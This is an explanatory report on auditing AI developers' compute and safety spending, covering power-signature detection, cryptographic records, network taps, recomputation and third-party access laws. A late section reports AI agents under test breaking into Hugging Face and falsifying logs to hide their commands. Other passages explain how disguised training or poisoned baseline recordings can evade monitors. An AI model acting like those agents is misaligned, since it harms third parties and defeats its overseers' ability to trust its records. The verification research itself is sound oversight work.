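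An electricity bill could help explain the example developer's missing hours. Suppose the developer says that its chips were idle for the 7 million chip-hours missing from its log, and that an idle chip with its share of the server uses 0.4 kilowatts instead of 1.4. If the chips were in fact busy, the site would have used an extra 7 million × 1.0 × 1.2 = 8.4 million kilowatt-hours. That is about 7% of what the site would use in a month with every chip busy, so the meter would register the difference.

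To notice the missing chip-hours in the site's power bill, the auditor would have to predict how much power the other 65 million chip-hours should have used, to within a few percent. This is hard because power use depends on the job and on how many customers are asking questions. It would be easier if the missing hours were run in a separate building with its own meter. The auditor could then compare that building's bill with the claim that it was idle, without predicting the rest of the site's power use.

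### What cloud providers can and cannot see

A cloud provider can use its billing records to tell an auditor how many chips a developer rented, what type they were, when the developer used them and which account paid. The provider also runs the building, so it can measure the machines' power use and the amount of data passing between them. It could even record network traffic to use as proof later.

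A provider normally can't see the customer's code, training data or model. Contracts and encryption protect these, and a customer that rents whole machines often installs its own operating system. The provider's bills therefore don't show whether the customer trained a model.

Developers can also divide their work among several cloud providers. If a developer spread the 5.7 million chip-hours needed to reach the European training threshold evenly over six providers, each would bill it for 950,000, and none would see enough compute to suspect a run at the threshold. Splitting a single training run this way would slow it down, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a project with several stages is easier to divide. A regulator would need to know which six providers the developer used and get the bills from all of them. The supplier lists in some companies' financial filings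 could help identify the providers.

Cloud providers aren't always neutral, either. Amazon and Google both sell computing to Anthropic and have invested in it, so a rule that restricted Anthropic's training could reduce both their sales and the value of their investments. Their bills are still better evidence than the developer's own log, because a provider that falsified them would also have to falsify its revenue.

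### Telling training from inference

An outsider can learn more than the number of chip-hours by looking at how power use changes from moment to moment. Chips that train a large model together calculate and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, and the whole group's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Scher and Thiergart note that the data centre's power use jumped by tens of megawatts at once when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Inference has no shared rhythm like this because customers' questions arrive at irregular times.

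In 2026, researchers tested several ways of using this difference, with sensors at increasing distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to look for anything unlike the work the operator had declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

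Each study also tested training that the operator tried to disguise.

| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Result for disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at a time, one reading per second | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip, 17 language models, five-second recordings | 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and non-AI work apart | At least 99% detected for three methods of disguise; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
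| Kimpson | One H200 chip, one small model, 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of training flagged | At least 99.9% for all five methods |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre, at least two readings per second | At least 96% of training runs detected, with false alarms in 1% of windows without training | The best method hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but at least 87% of runs were caught within a day |

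The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests differ so much. None of the researchers measured a real training run on thousands of chips. The facility meter is the only method in the table designed for that scale, and its results come from simulated data. The meter also detects non-training loads that have a similar regular cycle.

Even high accuracy can leave an auditor with many false alarms. In Rahman and Tajdari's main test, the classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Suppose 9,700 of the example developer's chips secretly train a model while the other 90,300 run inference. If the auditor classified each chip once and the errors were independent, she would get about 9,600 correct alarms and 2,800 false ones. She could reduce the false alarms by checking repeatedly, or by looking for large groups of flagged chips in one building. For the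 simulated facility meter, a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would mean about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a whole day, which allowed them to use a stricter limit of 0.1% per run.

### Who controls the sensor

The readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study count as outside evidence only if someone other than the developer collects them. A cloud provider can do this because it controls the machines' underlying hardware and management software. A developer that owns its data centre controls the software that reads the sensors, so it could substitute readings from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware would prevent this, but without that hardware the readings are another company-kept record.

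The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used avoids this problem because the auditor owns it. But the auditor needs physical access to the chips and probably continuous monitoring on site. Covering the example developer's chips would take 100,000 probes, one per chip. A single meter for the whole facility would be much cheaper, but an ordinary electricity meter would be too slow. Such meters often record power only every 15 minutes, while Kimpson and colleagues' method needs at least two readings per second.

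Kimpson's method also depends on the operator limiting the chip to permitted work, such as answering questions or sitting idle, while the verifier makes initial recordings of its current. The monitor later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from these recordings. It detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if the operator trains a model during the initial recording, the monitor may treat training as normal from then on. The verifier would not notice, because the monitor would still raise no alarms on permitted work.

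Volkswagen exploited a similar weakness with software that recognised when a car was being tested. After the initial recording, a verifier can run a known training job to check that the monitor raises the alarm. Kimpson found that this helps in some cases, but that if the recordings include a small amount of training, the monitor can miss some disguised training while still detecting the ordinary kind. The verifier would therefore also need to confirm what the chip was doing during the initial recording.

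### The cost of hiding training

Disguising training usually makes it less efficient. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the method that best avoided detection by the facility meter required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

This makes the other checks more effective. If the same penalty applied to a large run, training that normally takes 5.7 million chip-hours would take between 11 and 21 million. The example developer would then have to explain a gap of at least 15% of its monthly chip-hours instead of 8%. However, the methods tested so far may not be the most efficient, and a developer with more time and expertise could reduce the penalty by improving them.

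### Where the distinction stops helping

Developers routinely train models openly, so detecting training doesn't by itself show that a developer has broken a rule. If the example developer declares one training run and secretly carries out another, a facility meter may only confirm that the site does training. An auditor would have to check the job log against the times of the training and the chips used.

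The opposite problem arises with inference that helps to build a model, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning or writing synthetic data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become less reliable as the two grow more alike. It also notes that models can become more capable by using more compute during inference, which a rule aimed only at training would not cover.

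Power measurements are weakest when a job's classification depends on what the company does with the results. Suppose a developer has a model answer a million difficult questions. It might only score the answers, which would make the job an evaluation that European rules don't count, or it might train its next model on them. The chips do the same work to generate the answers in either case, and the developer may not decide how to use them until weeks later. To classify the job, an auditor would have to find out how the developer used the answers.

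## Records proved by hardware, cryptography and recomputation

Power readings can show that chips were busy, but not which model they ran or what the developer did with the results. Some researchers therefore want to make the developer's own records harder to fake. Their proposals use cryptography to lock in a record early, hardware that reports on its own work, and machines that rerun some of the computing jobs.

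### Attestation and assurance reports

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware or software about what ran on it. For example, a chip might sign a statement that it ran a certain program from 9:00 to 17:00 on 3 March. An assurance report is an accountant's signed opinion, for instance that a developer's compute figures for the year are fair. US accountants also call some of their work "attestation", which is unrelated to the chip kind.

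A chip follows a fixed rule and signs the result, which can be much more certain than an accountant's opinion but covers only a narrow fact. If a signed statement shows that a program called evals.py ran for 12,400 chip-hours, an accountant still has to weigh other evidence and judge whether those hours count as safety work, and whether other chips ran something else. She may face a lawsuit if she is careless.

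### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

A developer can use a hash to commit to a record without showing it. Suppose it sends its auditor the hash of March's job log on 1 April. In June the auditor chooses 300 jobs to check. If the developer then changes a label from "training" to "evaluation", the log will no longer match the April hash.

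The developer can pass this check without handing over the whole log. It can hash each job record, then keep hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the Merkle root, remains. To prove later that a particular record was among a million in the log, it reveals that record and about 20 hashes.

A commitment doesn't make a record accurate or complete. If the developer mislabelled a job or left it out, the hash preserves the false record. But the commitment forces the developer to decide what to falsify before it knows what the auditor will check, and prevents it from relabelling jobs later if a model turns out to be close to a threshold.

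Commitments can also help with jobs whose classification depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a developer logs a million model answers as an evaluation and commits to them, then commits to the training data for its next model. An auditor with access to both can check whether the answers appear in the training data.

### Chips that sign what they ran

To sign statements, a chip needs a secret key that its owner can't read. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If the statement includes a hash of the program that ran, an auditor can check whether the hash matches the program named in the developer's log.

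Some of this technology is already sold as confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts data and attests to the software handling it. Large training runs use thousands of chips, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the versions for AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

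Signed statements mainly improve accuracy, because the developer can't alter its log to shorten a job or change the program's name without contradicting them. They help with completeness only if the auditor gets a statement from every chip for every hour, including idle hours. They help less with classification, because a program that generates answers has the same hash whether the developer scores the answers or trains on them.

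The auditor also has to trust the company that designed the chip and controls its keys. Google designs its own AI chips, so an auditor using attestations from those chips to check Google's records would have to trust Google.

### Network taps

A network tap copies everything that passes through a cable. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 taps in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp traffic, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

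Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. A device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor. A glass splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the developer a copy of what the auditor receives, so the developer can check that the device sends nothing else. Both sides can also record when each hash arrived.

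With a tap in place, the developer no longer chooses which traffic to record. If it leaves a job out of its log but sends the results to a customer, the auditor has hashes that match no logged job. The developer could still secretly train a model inside the cluster, but it would have to send data past the tap to serve customers with that model or copy it to another site. Cankaya and colleagues warn that the developer could still hide some information in ordinary-looking model answers.

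The device is only a design so far. The one test in the paper is a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second would send about 320,000 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues don't expect speed to be the main obstacle, because other researchers have built devices that filter traffic at 100,000 megabits per second. They estimate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could do all the hashing with 13% of its capacity, but say the whole system still needs testing.

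The developer would also have to keep the original data so that it could answer questions about the hashes. At 200 bytes per token, this comes to 1,260 petabytes a year, or 45,000 large hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues put this at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They call the estimate pessimistic because it assumes a separate message for every token. However, it covers only answers to customers, and Cankaya lists the actual mix of data-centre traffic as an open question. If total traffic were ten times as large, the drives would cost about €225 million.

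Taps are easier to use for inference than for training. A few hundred chips can answer customers' questions on their own, so an auditor can tap the cables around each small group. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so the auditor would have to tap the cables around the entire cluster or monitor much larger flows of data inside it.

### Re-running a sample of jobs

An auditor can check whether the declared model produced an answer by rerunning the job on machines she trusts, using the recorded question, model and settings, and comparing the two answers. She needs to do this because the hash of an answer doesn't show which model produced it.

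The auditor needs to repeat only a random sample of the computations. By the same formula as for ledger entries, if 0.1% of records are false, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one, however large the cluster is. For the developer with 100,000 chips discussed earlier, 0.1% of its chip-hours is 72,000 a month. If it falsified no more than that, it would need more than six years to hide the 5.7 million chip-hours for a training run at the European threshold. This assumes that the auditor samples in proportion to chip-hours and that every check works.

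For a training job, the auditor can repeat individual steps, in each of which the model processes one batch of data and adjusts its parameters. She needs a copy of the parameters from just before the step. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one copy takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Keeping a copy from each of a million steps would take 810,000 terabytes. The developer could instead keep a copy from every thousandth step and recompute the steps in between when the auditor asks.

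Re-running jobs gives strong evidence that records are accurate, including whether a job was training or inference and which model it used. Combined with compute accounting, it can also reveal missing work. Suppose the developer logs 30 million chip-hours for answering customers, and the taps show that it sent them 144 trillion tokens. If re-runs suggest that a chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour, those answers needed only 20 million chip-hours. The other 10 million would be enough for a training run at the threshold, although the chips may have been idle between customer requests.

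Chips that are supposedly idle need a different test. Cankaya describes filling a machine's memory with random data and asking for pieces of it back under a time limit. If the machine returns them fast enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. Engineers have run early experiments, but nobody has yet shown that the test works reliably across a cluster.

### One request, from execution to verdict

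Cankaya's overview describes how these methods would work together. Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract and gets a 120-token answer, sent one token per message. Another customer then gets a 70-token answer. The tap hashes outgoing messages in groups of 150, an example size from Cankaya and colleagues.

1. The first customer's question passes the tap on its way into the cluster. The chips run the model, and the answer passes the tap on its way out.
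2. The tap hashes the first 150 outgoing messages, which contain the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. It has no information about what they mean.
3. The hash travels along a split fibre to both the auditor and the developer, who each record the time.
4. The developer calculates the hash from its own copy of the messages to check the tap. It stores the messages and notes in a list, called a manifest, which jobs the hash covers.
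5. Months later, the auditor picks this hash at random.
6. The developer loads the messages, the manifest entries and the settings for both jobs into a separate group of computers. These are in the developer's own building and have no other connection to the outside.
7. Each side has a simple computer there that it trusts. Each computer checks the messages against the hash and the manifest, then has a fast AI chip repeat the jobs. The AI chip doesn't receive the recorded answers, so it can't just copy them.
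8. Software checks whether the jobs followed the rules, for instance whether they used an approved model.
9. The trusted computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If there is no problem, the auditor learns only that this hash passed.

The developer fails the check outright if it can't produce messages that match the hash. If the recomputation gives a different answer, the developer may have named the wrong model or settings, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the trusted computers get different results, they release no verdict and both sides have to investigate.

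Cankaya designed this system for agreements between rival governments and recommends at least three sets of trusted computers from different suppliers. A developer and its national regulator could probably accept a simpler system, because a court can punish either of them for cheating.

Checking for an approved model is simple, but deciding whether a project is about safety takes judgement. Cankaya describes a method in which an AI system reads a company's private files and can only answer true, false, unsure or error. An auditor could use this to check, without seeing the code, whether a project matches a written definition of safety research. The AI could still make mistakes, or the developer could write files designed to mislead it.

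### Small numerical differences

Even without tampering, two runs of the same job can produce different answers because chips round their results. Suppose a chip keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 1,000.8 to 1,001. AI chips do sums in different orders depending on the software, the type of chip and how many requests they process together. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, which can change all the words after it.

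An auditor can accept small differences, but this leaves some room for cheating. Cankaya prefers to reproduce the original order of the sums. The developer would have to record the type of chip, the exact model, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch, which is the only item that changes from moment to moment.

Researchers have made progress on reproducing results exactly:

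- *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that imitates an AI chip's arithmetic, so an auditor doesn't need the same chip. Cankaya has demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion parameters, but has not yet made it fast.
- *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduced 100,000 random matrix multiplications without a single difference, though each matrix had only 16 rows and 16 columns.
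- *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) reports identical results whenever it repeated any of 44 tests on one Nvidia T4 chip, but cautions against assuming the same for other hardware.

Cankaya and colleagues also point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which published software for exactly repeatable results with its V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed.

Exact repetition adds more overhead in training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Existing settings for exact repetition reduce communication speed by 64% to 89% for one common way of dividing a larger model among chips. They propose writing new software to avoid this slowdown.

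### Trade secrets and false alarms

A developer won't want to give an auditor its models or its customers' conversations. In Cankaya's system the auditor receives only hashes and verdicts, and the confidential data never leave the building.

Hashes can still reveal short, predictable messages, because the auditor can hash every likely message and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover any plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

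The computers that repeat the jobs are a greater risk because they hold the developer's secrets and some belong to the auditor. The developer therefore gets a copy of everything these computers send out and compares it with the result from its own computer.

False alarms are harder to deal with, because an auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. Suppose hardware faults make 0.1% of accurate records fail a check. In 3,000 checks a month, an honest developer would cause about three alarms, and one that also falsified 0.1% of its records would cause about six. Such small numbers vary so much by chance that the auditor couldn't reliably tell the two developers apart after one month. After a year, she would expect about 36 alarms from the honest developer and 72 from the other, a much clearer difference.

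Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn how often innocent failures happen. They would also agree on a procedure for investigating alarms, in which the developer discloses more at each stage until both sides can tell whether a fault or cheating caused the alarm.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. A proof of training shows that a model came from running a declared training method on a particular dataset. The developer commits to the data and the model with hashes, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing either.

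Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness and takes far more computing.

The table shows what some systems have achieved. The Kaizen results come from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, and the VeriLoRA results come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. *zkDL* (2023) reports its own results.

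| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | How well a finished model performs on the auditor's test | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

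zkDL and Kaizen used different networks and methods, so their times aren't directly comparable. At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take 102 days, for a model tens of thousands of times smaller than the largest ones today. Fine-tuning is more manageable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds to prove a step in one of its smaller configurations, and less than 8 milliseconds to check the proof.

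If the auditor may see the data, re-running the training is much faster than proving it cryptographically. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports 6 seconds per step to train and audit a type of network that takes Kaizen almost 15 minutes per step.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by not proving the training. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This could support a claim that a model passed a safety test, but it doesn't show how much compute the training used. The 131 seconds is a sum of separate measurements on artificial data, not the time for one complete proof.

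Proofs of inference may be practical sooner. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. An auditor who wanted 3,000 such proofs would wait about 28 days with one chip, or less than seven hours with 100.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a plan for much larger training runs. The developer would commit to its training method, data and initial model, and publish hashes of intermediate results during training. Network taps would hash the messages between machines, because otherwise the developer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never happened. The auditor would then choose steps at random, and the developer would repeat them and prove that samples of the results matched the hashes.

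The proofs could include a running total of compute. The earlier example model has 200 billion parameters, so a step that trains it on 4 million tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. If the developer had committed to stay below 10^25 FLOP, valid proofs would exist for only about the first 2.08 million steps. A regulator would no longer have to rely on the developer's own estimate of the compute used in that run.

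Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly to make the training exactly repeatable. Baker and colleagues' RAND paper had reported an overhead of about 500,000 times for conventional proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months, but they list thirteen unsolved problems.

They consider proving the backward pass of training the riskiest part of their plan. They write that nobody has done this for a model with a million or more parameters, although zkDL and Kaizen both report doing it with about 10 million. They may mean that nobody has proved the exact arithmetic that AI chips perform, since earlier systems prove a simplified version. Their plan doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

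A proof of training is very strong evidence that the declared run happened as described. It can't rule out a second, undeclared run, and the running total of compute includes only the steps in the proof. If the developer used another model to write the training data, the compute used to write it would need its own record.

### Purpose-built secure hardware

Petrie and colleagues propose building verification into future AI chips. Each chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor with access to all the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. This processor would sign statements about the chip's work and combine them with statements from other chips. A developer could then prove that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train without revealing the exact amount.

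The case would erase the secret keys if someone tried to open it. The second processor could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping the chip from running large jobs without a licence.

This would cover accuracy and the total for every chip with the device, and could help with classification because the processor would have access to more than the program's name. But it is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who favour a different approach, estimate that suitable chips would take six to ten years to develop and install. Secure hardware has known weaknesses, and Cankaya doubts that it will fully withstand attacks by a highly capable owner in the near future, if ever.

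The methods differ in what an auditor has to trust and in how close they are to use:

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | The hash function | In everyday use elsewhere; a proposal for compute records |
| Chips that sign statements | The chip's designer and the protection of its keys | On sale for some uses; a proposal for counting compute |
| Network taps | Her own hashing device, and that no untapped connection leaves the cluster | In use at stock exchanges; a design for AI clusters |
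| Re-running jobs | The computer that compares the results | Prototypes on small models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The mathematics and the proof software, plus taps to link the proof to real chips | Prototypes for small networks and fine-tuning; a design for the largest models |
| Purpose-built hardware | The design, manufacture and casing of every device | Design |

### Chips outside the system

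A developer can pass every check on its declared chips and still hide others, like the 10,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example. The taps around its known clusters would record nothing from the hidden chips, and no sample of declared jobs would include the jobs run on them.

Purpose-built hardware could make hidden chips harder to use. Petrie and colleagues suggest the second processor could block the chip unless it received an update about every three months. A developer would then have to keep getting updates for chips it claimed not to have. But this wouldn't affect the millions of chips companies already own. An auditor would still need outside measurements to find those.

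## Access for outside auditors, evaluators and inspectors

An auditor can't read a job log, tap a cable or count the chips in a building unless the developer grants access or a law forces it to. Third-party access is the right of an outside auditor, evaluator or inspector to have access to a company's systems, records, sites and staff. In 2026 two US states, the White House and AI developers made plans for outside audits or evaluations, but outsiders would learn little about compute use or safety spending under most of these plans.

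### Four questions about access

| Question | Answer that weakens an audit | Answer that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| What may the outsider see? | Summaries and finished reports | Raw logs, contracts, sites and staff |
| Who chooses what she sees? | The company | The outsider, partly at random |
| Who hires and pays her? | The company | A regulator or a common fund |
| Who receives the findings? | The company, which can edit them | A regulator, in full |

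The choice of evidence matters most for completeness, because an auditor can't find a computing cluster if the company never gives her its logs. Her pay affects whether she reports an unwelcome finding, and who receives her report determines whether anyone can act on it.

### Illinois: a yearly audit that the developer arranges

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law goes further than those in California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

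Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. It has no procedure for disagreements between the auditor and the developer about what is necessary. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor gives her report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, so officials may never read the passages that would help them most.

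The audit covers one section of the Act. That section deals mainly with safety frameworks and transparency reports and doesn't mention compute or spending records. An auditor still has a good argument for seeing compute records. The developer must publish a transparency report for every new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the auditor can't tell whether any reports are missing without knowing how much compute each model used.

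The auditor's argument for seeing spending records is weaker. She has to check whether the developer kept to its framework, so she could ask for these records if the framework promised a certain budget or number of staff. She must also assess whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the rules, which might justify some questions about their resources.

As in California, each developer decides for itself whether it has passed the compute threshold. A developer that decides it hasn't is not required to hire an auditor, so the Act assigns no outsider to check that decision.

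### California's verifiers and the White House accord

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". These organizations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the results.

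But SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations, so it gives nobody a right to see compute or spending records. The organisations must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to include what they found at the companies. A developer may still want an audit to protect itself in court. If someone sues over harm caused by its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

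In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord calls for stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. The government announced no way to enforce it. The controls Duball describes concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems, so an auditor would probably see compute or spending records only if a company chose to include them.

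### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier that month, Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says these agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord.

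OpenAI says it will give the evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, unfinished models and technical documents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some of this would help an auditor estimate the compute behind a particular model. METR, for instance, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. But the assessments cover how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards work, not the company's total chip-hours or its safety budget.

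OpenAI also keeps considerable control over the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

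*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned an unlogged cluster, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before reporting it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could still report the refusal.

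thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI calls them a first phase.

Anthropic's plan comes closest to an audit of safety compute, because its evaluators would monitor figures such as the 6% estimate for safety work. If they could choose jobs from the underlying log and question the staff who labelled those jobs, they could check whether the figures are accurate and the jobs are classified correctly. They would still need access to the financial ledger to check how much the company spent on safety.

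### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

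METR accepted no fee, but OpenAI gave it free model access worth about $400,000. The investigators needed the models to read more than a thousand records of agents' work, many millions of words long. The main model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, funded it and supplied the tool.

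METR's need for future access probably threatened its independence more than the free credits did. METR spent the credits on reading the records, so they didn't enrich it as a cash fee would have. But Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

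OpenAI also decided much of what METR could examine. It set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which ended before the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. METR couldn't retrieve records itself and had to ask OpenAI for them.

The first set of about 285 records contained only those OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR noted that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited METR back and supplied 1,196 records from a broader search, some of which were in the first set. Wijk and colleagues then ran a check very close to an auditor's tracing test, drawing 100 messages at random from a message board the agents had used and looking for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded from this that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages.

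This was a good test of one set of OpenAI's data against another, but it couldn't reveal activity missing from both. METR found signs that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less.

More than 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified to hide which commands they had run. These were small experiments and easy to spot, but they matter to compute auditors because agents can falsify a job log even if every employee is honest.

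OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could say whether the cuts mattered, and it wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report still included embarrassing findings, such as that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so OpenAI didn't use its power to suppress the main results. But readers can't see what was removed and have to rely on METR's account of it.

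### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking its intellectual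 property.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In their statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they added that the investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers described in an open letter, but they didn't explain what it was. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

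An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and to keep the details private. But the dispute could make access less useful whichever side is right. Auditors depend on employees to tell them which records exist and what a job's name means, and employees who don't know what they may say will probably say less. An access agreement could reduce this problem by listing what staff may discuss with the evaluator.

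### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

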